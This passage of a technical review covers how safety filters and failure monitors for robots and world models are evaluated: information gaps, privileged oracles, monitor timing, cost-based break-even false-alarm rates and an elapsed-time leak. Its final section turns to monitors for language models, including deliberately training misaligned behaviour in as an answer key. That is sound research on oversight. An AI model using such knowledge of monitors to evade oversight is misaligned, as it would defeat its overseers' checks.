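*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates the opposite error. Cao and Bansal added a slippery region where a simulated car travels 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Existing camera-based filters underestimated the danger, and the car hit an obstacle. In Nakamura and colleagues' test, the same increase in speed would widen the car's tightest turn to 1.2 m and move the point of no return from 1.02 m to 1.20 m. A filter that had the exact position but used the old dynamics would also turn too late. The privileged filter in that test had both the true state and the true dynamics, which are separate kinds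 of privileged information.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted latent with the one inferred from the next image. When the prediction errors grow, the filter covers a wider range of possible states and acts as if the worst of them were true.

Designers can also withhold part of the true state from a privileged filter. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) uses a privileged filter to train a camera-based one for robots that move among people. The privileged filter uses an estimate of a pedestrian's velocity because the exact value would widen the information gap between the two filters.

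### When the camera doesn't show the danger

The heating and pouring experiments by Kim and colleagues are a useful contrast because the camera misses something important in both. The heating experiment has what they call an estimation gap, where the observations don't show whether the system is violating its safety constraint now, in this case that the wax must stay below 72°C. Pouring rice from an opaque bottle has a prediction gap, where a failure is visible once it happens but can't be predicted reliably from the observations.

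#### Measuring what an observation reveals

To test for an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation *X* and the safety label *Y*, which is "safe" or "unsafe":

*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty left after seeing it. Dividing the difference by *H*(*Y*) gives a score from 0, if the observation gives no information about safety, to 1, if it fully determines the label.

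The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate for images, so Kim and colleagues train a simple classifier on the encoded observations and measure its cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when the classifier assigns high probability to a wrong label. On average this penalty can't be smaller than the true remaining uncertainty, so subtracting it from *H*(*Y*) gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

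Accuracy would be a worse measure because most moments are safe. If 10% of the images showed overheated wax, a classifier that always answered "safe" would be 90% accurate but provide no information. The wax results show a milder version of this problem.

| Observation | Wax: share of uncertainty removed | Wax: accuracy | Rice: share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.962 |
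| Infrared camera (wax) or touch sensor (rice) | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.221 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.968 |

The ordinary camera's images remove less than a quarter of the uncertainty about the wax, despite its 87% accuracy. This estimate is fairly rough because it comes from 40 recordings, a tenth of which were set aside for the final evaluation. It is also a lower bound, so a low estimate could come from a poor encoder or classifier.

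The ordinary camera does very well with rice because the label concerns whether a spill has already happened, so this test can't detect a prediction gap. To test prediction, Kim and colleagues had the world models predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. The models usually agreed, so their overall F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.988 for the camera-only model and 0.991 for the model with touch. When the models disagreed, the scores were 0 and 0.738, respectively.

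#### What the failures with the wax show

Another filter in the same study is evidence against attributing the 85-point difference between the wax filters with and without an infrared camera to an information gap. This filter used only the ordinary camera when running, but Kim and colleagues had trained its world model to reconstruct infrared images.

| Camera when running | Infrared in training | Pan lifted | Infrared brightness when the filter intervened |
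|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Ordinary and infrared | yes | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Ordinary | yes | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The last filter had no more information at run time than the first, yet it lifted the pan every time. The information gap in this score is therefore about zero, and the 85-point difference is a method gap. A rule that lifted the pan immediately in every trial would get a perfect score without a camera. The original filter often intervened, but its fallback policy hadn't learned that lifting the pan would help.

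The lack of temperature data affects when the filter intervenes. Kim and colleagues counted wax as overheated when its brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. The filter with infrared usually intervened just before that point, while the filter trained with infrared but run on an ordinary camera intervened earlier and less consistently. A score that rewarded heating the wax for as long as was safe would have shown an information gap.

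A simulation in the same study suggests why the original fallback policy failed. A vehicle has to leave a hot area before it overheats, but the ordinary image shows the damage only after the vehicle has left. The filter trained on these images learned to stop the vehicle inside the hot area, where it overheated. Because no image showed the overheating, staying put counted as safe in training.

### Why a filter treats indistinguishable states alike

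Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a safety filter must make a mistake when an action is safe in one state and hazardous in another, but both states produce the same observation. The filter receives the same input in both states, so it must return the same answer, which either allows the hazard or blocks the safe action. The robot in the storeroom had the same problem because it couldn't tell whether the heater was on. If the filter has a memory, the argument applies to any two histories that look identical.

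If two states look the same to a filter, it must accept an action with the same probability in both, even if it decides partly at random. So if the hazardous and safe cases have the same mix of appearances, the filter is no more likely to accept a safe action than a hazardous one.

The rice experiment nearly matches this situation. Kim and colleagues set the thresholds of two filters so that each should allow about 12% of the movements that cause a spill. They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

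| Filter | Pours allowed, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 14% | 18% |
| Ordinary camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

The camera-only filter allowed nearly the same share of pours whether or not the bottle contained rice, as the argument predicts. Both filters spilled equally often, so the camera-only filter's only disadvantage was that it blocked more safe pours. If the images give no clue to the contents, a camera-only filter that allows 14% of spills can't allow more than about 14% of harmless pours on average. Most of the 42-point difference would then be due to the camera-only filter not knowing the contents. This is much stronger evidence than the wax trials, because the two filters have the same miss rate and the score counts unnecessary interventions.

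An encoder can create the same problem even if the sensors measure the full state. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) consider a cart that balances a pole on a track 4 m wide. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but discards the cart's position and speed. They started one cart at rest in the middle of the track and another 1.5 m to one side, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s. The poles moved identically, so the latents were identical, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track.

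No controller or filter that receives only these latents could have saved both carts. It would have to push them in the same way, and without friction their difference in speed would stay at 0.5 m/s. After 5 seconds they would be 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 m apart, the full width of the track, and soon afterwards at least one would have left it. The world model's predictions don't reveal the problem, because it can predict the pole perfectly.

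The remedy depends on where the information was lost. If two states produce the same image, every encoder gives them the same latent, and only another sensor or an action that reveals the difference can help. If the images differ but the encoder gives them the same latent, a better encoder can separate them. Under the definitions used here, information missing from the image can contribute to the information gap, while performance lost only because of the encoder is part of the method gap.

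*Latent Safety Filters* measures how far true safety can fall among states that share a latent, which it calls the fibre defect. In a test with learned encoders, where safety was scaled from 0 at the edge of the track to 1 in the middle, the median estimated defect was 0.80 for ordinary encoders and 0.03 for encoders also trained to output the cart's position. The world model's prediction error was slightly higher on average for the better encoders, so an evaluator who looked only at prediction error might have chosen the wrong ones.

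### Counting the overlap

Computing the fibre defect requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety. If cases are only labelled "safe" or "unsafe", the defect reaches its maximum as soon as one latent covers both a safe and an unsafe case, so it can't rank encoders. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore introduce a measure based on recorded actions and their outcomes.

Pairs of latents and actions are grouped into cells, with similar latents and similar actions in the same cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. Suppose the records contain 1,000 safe actions and 200 hazardous ones in four cells.

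| Cell | Safe actions | Hazardous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 1 |
| C | 150 | 39 |
| D | 50 | 160 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every action in B, C and D, including 300 + 150 + 50 = 500 safe actions, an overlap of 50%. A filter that refuses only those three cells achieves this minimum.

The single hazard in cell B accounts for more than half of the overlap. If the filter is allowed to miss one hazard in 200, it can accept cell B, and its refusals fall to 20%. Overlap also depends on cell size. Splitting B into one cell with 290 safe actions and another with 10 safe actions and the hazard lowers the overlap from 50% to 21%, although the encoder hasn't changed. If each cell contained only one recorded action, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. Overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the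 same data at a similar resolution, but it doesn't limit filters that can make different decisions within a cell.

Mootz and colleagues applied this measure to a simulated ball that must reach a goal in a U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block appears in a random place. The filter receives two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, and checks each action, which is a set of five pushes. If it rejects the action, the ball brakes. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

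They compared three latents: a planner latent from a world model trained without safety labels, a jointly trained latent from a world model that also learned to predict the labels, and a safety latent from a separate encoder trained only for safety. With 100 groups of latents and nine groups of actions, the overlap was 96–97% for the planner latent, 94–96% for the jointly trained latent and 44–46% for the safety latent. With 200 groups of latents, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the planner latent and 37% for the safety latent, but the difference remained large.

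A more direct test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner latent rejected the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116, so it was wrong about one scene in every pair. The filter on the safety latent classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs. The block was visible in the images, so the planner's encoder had discarded it.

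### A full-state classifier that isn't a ceiling

To compare the filters fairly, Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it to miss about 2% of hazards. The classifier gives each action a danger score, and the filter refuses actions that score at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, they scored 598 hazardous actions that they hadn't used for training and picked the 11th lowest score. If a new hazard comes from the same distribution, the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 11 in 599, or 1.8%. This limit holds even for a bad classifier, but a bad classifier has to refuse more safe actions to meet it.

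Two reference filters used the same classifier, one trained on the ball's position and velocity alone and the other on the full state, which includes the block's position. The table shows the share of safe actions that each filter refused at three permitted miss rates.

| Input to the classifier | 0.2% of hazards missed | 2% missed | 20% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and velocity | 84.0% | 55.6% | 8.2% |
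| Full state | 60.0% | 25.9% | 5.0% |
| Planner latent | 66.8% | 30.2% | 4.1% |
| Jointly trained latent | 64.3% | 31.8% | 4.2% |
| Safety latent | 28.0% | 16.1% | 4.4% |

At the 2% level, the filter that reads the full state rejects 25.9% of safe actions, while the filter on the learned safety latent rejects 16.1%. The full-state filter is therefore not an upper bound on performance.

The simulation is deterministic, so the full state and the proposed pushes determine whether the ball will touch anything. A perfect full-state filter would therefore refuse no safe actions and miss no hazards. The 25.9% is due entirely to the classifier, which has two modest hidden layers and must learn the geometry of the maze and the motion of the ball from examples. The safety encoder is a larger network that has already learned to organize the relevant information for predicting hazards, so the small classifier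 on top of it has less to learn. Mootz and colleagues warn that their figures don't establish the best possible classifier for each input.

The training labels may have made every filter worse. Mootz and colleagues trained all the encoders and classifiers on an earlier version of the labels, which ignored contacts during the pushes themselves, but evaluated them on labels that included those contacts. Even the full-state classifier therefore learned a slightly different task from the one it was tested on.

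The full-state row is still informative as a test of this classifier. Adding the block's position to the ball's position and velocity cut refusals from 55.6% to 25.9%, so the classifier used that information well. The safety latent's refusal rate was 16.1% and a perfect filter's would be zero, so the limits of the permitted observations can account for at most about 16 points of unnecessary refusals at this miss rate, and probably far fewer, because the images show the block.

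Filters matched on overall miss rate can still differ substantially in how often they miss each type of hazard. The filters on the planner latent and the safety latent each missed about 2% of hazards overall, but the planner latent's filter missed 15.3% of hazards caused by the block, compared with 2.9% for the safety latent's filter. The planner latent's filter caught more of the wall hazards, which offset those misses, but its overall miss rate would rise if the block caused a larger share of hazards.

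#### Running the filters with a planner

The figures so far come from recorded random pushes. Mootz and colleagues also ran each filter with a planner meant to get the ball to the goal. In 109 of the 150 episodes, the block didn't cut the ball off from the goal. Each episode ended when the ball reached the goal or touched something, or after 60 actions. The first three result columns in the table cover those 109 episodes, and the last two cover all 150.

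| Filter | Braked at least once | Ran out of time | Reached the goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 50% | 22% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 79% | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 81% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 57% | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The full-state and safety-latent filters performed almost equally well here, although the safety latent had a clear advantage on recorded actions. They reached the goal in 74% and 72% of episodes respectively, a difference of two or three episodes, and ran out of time equally often. The full-state filter had fewer collisions, at about 3% against 7%, but the difference is roughly five episodes and may be due to chance.

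Several differences between the tests could explain this. The planner proposes purposeful moves, so the full-state filter may have made many of its unnecessary refusals in situations the planner seldom creates. A refusal also matters less when the planner can try something else after braking. The safety latent also had a different classifier in this test. It was trained together with the latent's encoder and refused 19.4% of safe recorded actions at the 2% level, instead of 16.1%. The 2% guarantee applies to hazards like those in the random data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to the planner's actions for future work.

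The full-state filter isn't optimal in this test either, so the tie doesn't show that the safety latent has reached the limit for this task. An evaluator could get an exact reference by copying the simulator state before each move, applying the proposed pushes, braking, and checking whether the ball touches anything. Mootz and colleagues already label their recorded actions in much this way. Running the planner with this check as the filter would show how many episodes ran out of time because of unnecessary refusals, and how many because the planner kept proposing hazardous moves.

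## Failure monitors for robots and the perfect detector

A safety filter checks each action before the robot takes it. A runtime monitor instead tracks the run and raises an alarm when it predicts or detects failure. A separate response, such as a recovery routine or a reset, then has to handle the problem. The natural oracle for a monitor is a perfect detector, which is given each run's outcome from the first step. It makes no detection errors, so it shows how much a better monitor could improve results with a given response.

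Most of the robots in this section run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

### How researchers score a monitor

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a failure monitor usually works. The monitor produces a score at every step and raises an alarm when the score first exceeds a threshold. That step is the detection time. The detection rate is the share of failed runs with an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful runs with one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

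The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises the trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *SAFE* (2025) uses each run's highest score for this calculation, because crossing the threshold once is enough to raise an alarm.

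An AUROC calculated this way ignores when the alarm came. Bhardwaj and colleagues' monitor estimates a robot's progress from the model's internal activations and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule. Its AUROC over whole simulated runs was 0.909. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. One version of the SAFE monitor had a higher AUROC, 0.930, but had caught only 8% by halfway.

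Average detection time alone is no better, because a monitor that always raises an alarm at the first step gets a perfect score. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, therefore combine detection time with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. They treat a missed failure as if it were detected at the end of the episode, then average over thresholds to get a score called AUCPDT, where lower is better. In one set of simulated tests, an existing monitor separated failures from successes almost perfectly but had an AUCPDT of 0.31. Their own monitor was slightly worse at separating them but did so earlier, and had an AUCPDT of 0.18.

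Whether an alarm is late also depends on the reference point. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares alarms with when the failure began. Seligmann and colleagues avoid marking such a time because the choice is arbitrary when a robot can retry. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead count an alarm as timely if it comes after the disturbance and early enough for a new plan to take effect while at least one of their tested repairs still works. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 1,080 runs that they disturbed, so the usual detection rate would have been 100%, but the alarm was timely in only 77.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed.

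### What a perfect detector can and cannot show

By definition, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, no false alarms and a detection time of zero, so the useful result is how much acting on its alarms helps. If the gain is small, a better monitor won't help much until the response improves. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that perfect failure prediction would raise the success rates of language-model agents by at most 4 to 8 percentage points.

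Like any oracle that knows the future, a perfect detector outperforms real monitors partly because it knows how chance events will turn out. If a run fails because of a random slip at step 90, no sensor reading at step 1 could have revealed it.

### Which failures could still be saved

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used saved simulator states to test what could still have been done at each point in a run. They ran two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated manipulation tasks with a limit of 220 steps. Of 1,562 ordinary runs, 262 failed. They started 128,340 continuations, or branches, from 10,083 saved states, and each branch used one of two responses.

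The first response, "continue", lets the policy carry on while adding small random disturbances to the arm. The second, "recover", runs a fixed script of 20 or 30 steps in which the arm freezes, sometimes lowers and opens its gripper, and retracts. The policy then takes over again. Neither response gets extra time.

A saved state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success at 50% or more. This required at least three successes in four branches, or ten in 16 when a close result made more branches necessary. The table shows how many failed runs contained at least one recoverable state. LIBERO-Plus is a set of perturbed tasks, and the weakened policy had noise added to its movements.

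| Policy and tasks | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| Weakened OpenVLA-OFT, less noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| Weakened OpenVLA-OFT, more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

With both responses available, 34 of the 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures on LIBERO-Plus were recoverable, up from 14 with "continue" alone. The robot, the failures and the information available to the detector are the same in both cases, so how much a perfect detector can achieve depends on the available responses. In the other 32 runs, neither response had a good chance of success even with a perfect alarm, though a better recovery routine might save some of them.

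The 14 runs also depend on the random disturbances. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues removed the disturbances, continuing never succeeded in the 61 failures they could replay exactly, as expected from a deterministic policy. The script still gave 31 of those runs a recoverable state, so its benefit doesn't come only from the added noise.

With the weakened policy, running the script did worse than continuing. This is consistent with the rule that adding available actions can't lower the best achievable score, because that rule assumes the robot can choose between responses. A system that always ran the script after an alarm would fail some runs that would have succeeded if it had let the policy continue.

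The last recoverable state often came early. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, it came at a median of step 44 with "continue" and step 64 with the script. With "continue", every real monitor raised its alarm too late in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible. But this is weak evidence of poor timing, since an alarm at a random step also came too late in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

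### The break-even false-alarm rate

An alarm can be worthwhile even if it comes too late to rescue the current attempt, because stopping a run that would fail anyway saves time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate when this saving outweighs the cost of unnecessary resets. They give each reset a cost of 1 and each simulation step a cost of *c*. After a reset or a failure, the robot starts a new attempt drawn from the same mix of tasks. *C* is the expected cost of completing a task without a monitor.

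Suppose a share *p* of attempts would fail. The monitor detects a share *d* of these failures at an average step *t*, while an undetected failure continues to step *L*. The robot needs a reset either way, so stopping early saves only the remaining steps. The average saving per attempt is

*p* × *d* × *c*(*L* − *t*).

The monitor also raises an alarm in a share *f* of the attempts that would have succeeded, at an average step *t*′. Without the alarm these attempts would have finished at step *L*′. Each false alarm leads to a reset and a new attempt, less the cost of the steps that the interrupted run no longer takes. The average loss per attempt is

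(1 − *p*) × *f* × [1 + *c*(*t*′ − *L*′) + *C*].

Setting the saving equal to the loss gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

*f*\* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × *c*(*L* − *t*) / [1 + *c*(*t*′ − *L*′) + *C*].

The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for too long.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of attempts that fail, *p* | 0.1372 |
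| Share of failures detected, *d* | 0.879 |
| Length of a failed run, *L* | 220 steps |
| Average alarm time in failed runs, *t* | 133.0 steps |
| Average time of a false alarm, *t*′ | 61.9 steps |
| Average natural length of the interrupted successes, *L*′ | 116.0 steps |
| Cost of completing a task without a monitor, *C* | 0.2972 resets |

A successful run of median length, 97 steps, costs a tenth of a reset, so *c* = 0.1/97 ≈ 0.00103. Stopping a failure at step 133 saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets. A false alarm costs 1 − 0.056 + 0.297 = 1.241 resets, as much as about 14 correct alarms save. The break-even rate is therefore

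*f*\* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241 ≈ 1.0%.

The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, although its designers had set the threshold to give about 5% on validation data. With the values above, the average net loss is 0.067 resets per attempt. Only 80% of attempts succeed with the monitor, so the loss per completed task is 0.067/0.80 ≈ 0.084 resets. This matches the measured increase of 0.0835 resets (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139), a 28% rise over the figure without a monitor.

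A perfect detector has *d* = 1 and *t* = 0. Stopping a failure at once saves all 220 steps, worth 0.227 resets, so the break-even rate rises to 0.159 × 0.227 / 1.241 ≈ 2.9%. The exact figure ranges from 2.78% to 3.32%, depending on which successful runs get interrupted and when. For π0.5, it was between 2.02% and 2.39%. These limits are the highest false-alarm rates at which a monitor that caught every failure immediately would still break even.

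These limits depend on the assumed cost of a run relative to a reset. If a median successful run cost half a reset instead of a tenth, the same formula would give a limit of roughly 10% for OpenVLA-OFT. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and the simple monitor increased costs at all of them.

The model leaves out damage, which matters more for safety. Suppose each undetected failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and each correct alarm came in time to prevent it. The saving per correct alarm would rise from 0.09 to 1.09 resets, and *C* would rise to 0.456. The simple monitor's break-even rate would then be about 11%, above its false-alarm rate of 7.25%, so it would be worth using. The 3% limit therefore applies to robots whose failures only waste time and shouldn't be used for a robot that can burn someone.

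### Good detection scores without savings

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared the usual detection measures with intervention cost across 15 combinations of a real monitor and a set of test runs. The detection and timing measures were AUCPDT, three versions of AUROC, and whether alarms came before the last recoverable state. A monitor passed a test if the whole confidence interval for its result was better than the reference value. The monitors passed 61 of the 75 detection and timing tests, but none of the 15 combinations passed on intervention cost, where the reference was never intervening.

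A monitor that failed wasn't necessarily harmful, because the interval may have included zero. The 75 tests also overlap heavily, so Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues treat the counts as descriptive. It is possible to pass the cost test, since a deliberately unfair monitor with access to the outcome label did so on all four sets of runs.

Comparing a monitor with random alarms is a much weaker test. Five of the 15 combinations passed it, but a monitor with deliberately reversed scores passed it on all four sets.

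When alarms started the recovery script instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, for the two policies at full strength, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms, five of eight configurations never raised an alarm in the final test.

Monitors did help in some tests where failures were common. For the weakened OpenVLA-OFT policy, a SAFE-style monitor did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest saving was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a setting where 34% of runs failed. At that failure rate, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.52 instead of 0.16, so the monitor has more time to save for each success it could interrupt. The earlier count includes no such wins, perhaps because its intervals account for similarities between variants of the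 same task and are usually wider.

*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports another favourable case, in which a real robot packing reels had 18 failures in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them, and predefined recovery routines corrected 13. The robot completed 35 trials, with no unnecessary recoveries. A monitor should be useful in these conditions, because failures were frequent and recovery often worked. The absence of false alarms is less conclusive because the sample is small. If the 18 failures occurred in separate trials, only 22 trials were free of failures, and a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 13% per trial would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in them.

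Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues acknowledge several limits of *RESCUE*. All its runs were simulated, the prices weren't measured on a deployed robot, and the study tested only one recovery script. LIBERO-Plus has many task variants but only ten underlying tasks, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow. Every failure was a timeout, which affects both the detection scores and the costs.

### When a step counter looks like a perfect detector

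Successful runs in *RESCUE* stopped when the robot completed the task, while every failed run continued to step 220. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a "monitor" that only counts the batches of actions the robot has carried out. Its highest score was always larger in a failed run than in a successful one, so it reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all 18 validation splits and three further tests.

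The counter matches the perfect detector on this measure, even though it gives every run the same score at step 50. The same leak can inflate the measured performance of real monitors, especially those whose scores tend to grow with time. The simple monitor from the cost calculation had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs but 0.637 when the researchers used only an early part of each run.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, examined this problem across several published tests. They derive a limit on how well a clock can do from the lengths of the runs alone. Suppose the clock raises an alarm in every run longer than τ steps. Let *F*_S(τ) be the share of successful runs that have ended by then, and *F*_F(τ) the same share for failed runs. The clock detects a share 1 − *F*_F(τ) of failures and correctly leaves a share *F*_S(τ) of successes alone. Balanced accuracy, the average of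 these two shares, is therefore

½ [1 + *F*_S(τ) − *F*_F(τ)].

A clock's maximum score is the highest value over all τ. If 90% of successful runs and no failed runs have ended by step 100, a clock that raises an alarm at that step scores 0.95 without using any observations of the robot. Li and colleagues found that the maximum was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of runs.

They also calibrated and scored a clock in the same way as FIPER, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images and uncertain actions. The time-weighted score in the table gives less credit for later detections. The last column includes only runs still in progress at a quarter of the maximum episode length, and a clock always scores 0.5 in that column.

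| Task | Balanced accuracy: FIPER | Balanced accuracy: clock | Time-weighted: FIPER | Time-weighted: clock | FIPER at the quarter mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 | too few runs |

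The clock equalled or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. On PushT, both detected nearly all failures, but FIPER raised false alarms in 56% of successful runs, compared with 6% for the clock. However, the clock can raise an alarm only after most successful runs would have finished, and it scored below FIPER on the time-weighted measure on all five tasks, though only slightly on PushChair.

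On Stacking, the clock did badly because Li and colleagues calibrated its threshold on a separate set of successful runs. A clock with the best threshold for the test runs could have scored 0.99.

Li and colleagues confirmed in a controlled experiment that the stopping rule was enough to cause the effect. They ran a fixed robot policy for 816 new episodes. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every episode had the same length and 0.965 when successful episodes ended at success.

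A deployed monitor can legitimately use elapsed time, and a simple timeout may be a sensible safeguard. But to test whether a monitor recognises trouble, an evaluator should report its score beside the score obtained from elapsed time alone, and compare runs that are still in progress at the same step. The same-step comparison is limited because the runs still in progress at later steps are a different and often harder group, which may include few successes.

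Li and colleagues also tested how much images add to a monitor that already has the elapsed time and the robot's own state and actions. In 1,248 episodes of equal length, images raised the AUROC by only 0.0035, against a target of 0.02 set in advance. The test covered two tasks and one image-based method, and the policy's actions may already reflect what its cameras showed. The result therefore doesn't establish that cameras are of little use for monitoring.

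### Replacing the simulator's answers with sensors

A monitor may also depend on privileged information at run time. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse their monitor performed when they replaced the simulator's object outlines with those from a trained image model.

The monitor estimates which parts of the image influence the robot's next action. It uses object outlines, or masks, to measure how much of this influence comes from the objects named in the instruction, other objects and the gripper. It then compares the pattern over time with that of a successful run, allowing for differences in speed. If the mismatch stays above a threshold for three seconds, the monitor stops the robot. For example, a robot told to put a bowl on a plate would soon trigger the monitor if the stove kept influencing its actions instead.

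Darwish and colleagues used four policies and reworded instructions. The first version took all its masks from the simulator. In the second, a trained model outlined the objects, but the simulator still supplied the gripper's mask. In a further test, the trained model also tracked the gripper. The table shows the share of failed runs that each version stopped.

| Policy | Failed runs | All masks from the simulator | Learned object masks only | Learned object and gripper masks |
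|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67 | 87% | 82% | 76% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15 | 87% | 87% | 93% |
| UniVLA | 25 | 96% | 92% | 84% |
| π0.5 | 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All four | 118 | 90% | 86% | 82% |

Replacing the object masks with learned ones lowered detection by at most five points for any policy, and lost four detections out of 106 in total. Two of the losses came from errors in the learned masks, and the other two occurred because the image model treated the cabinet and its three drawers as one object. False stops stayed at 3–5% of successful runs.

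The five-point loss was measured with a gripper mask that was still privileged. When the trained model also had to find the gripper, its mask spread into the arm, and detection fell by 11 points for OpenVLA and 12 for UniVLA compared with the full set of simulator masks. A real robot could calculate its gripper's position from its joint angles, so the smaller loss may be realistic, but only if the camera's position is known accurately. The gain for OpenVLA-OFT is one extra detection in 15 runs and could easily be due to chance.

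Darwish and colleagues used a component oracle well, because they recalibrated the monitor for the learned object masks and kept the policies and stopping rule the same. They didn't test the masks on real camera images, where objects may be harder to outline. The episode-length leak may also have raised the overall detection rates, since runs ended at success or after 20 seconds and the comparison with other signals doesn't include elapsed time. The leak would affect the comparison between masks less, because all the versions were tested on the same runs.

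Even readings from a robot's own joints can look more informative in simulation than they would be in reality. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) studied simulated runs that the robot had wrongly logged as successes, using the simulator's object positions to determine the true outcome. A classifier that used only joint velocities caught 97% of these errors when the robot had to pass a cube between two arms and 65% when it had to insert a peg. On the peg task, a classifier that used the final camera image caught 94%.

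Bedi warns that the results for joint velocities are too optimistic. The simulator added no sensor noise, and some of the differences that separated success from failure were only about one part in a thousand. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so the classifier could pick up some of this privileged information from the arms' movements, even though it never received the position directly.

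## Monitors for language models scored against known labels

An evaluator can check a robot monitor's alarms against the simulator's record of the run, but no such record exists for a language model. Even reading all of the model's output may not reveal whether the code it wrote works, or whether it has an aim its developers didn't intend. To score a monitor, researchers have to make an answer key and keep it from the monitor.

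Some researchers write extra tests for a program and run them only when scoring. Others train an unwanted behaviour into a model so they know what an auditor should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) takes this approach because the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown. Researchers can also construct examples with known labels and hide those labels from the detector.

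### Performance gap recovered

A model trained on the known labels but tested without them sets a more informative ceiling than one that can see the labels during testing. The latter would get a perfect score, which isn't a useful standard.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built such a ceiling to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had a small language model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on the true labels and used its score as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

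PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline).

The performance gap recovered is 0 if the large model does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. With an extra training term that rewards confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%.

The ceiling model has privileged information only during training. At test time it reads the same inputs as the other large model, so the difference between their scores is part of the method gap, even if nobody could eliminate that difference without true labels.

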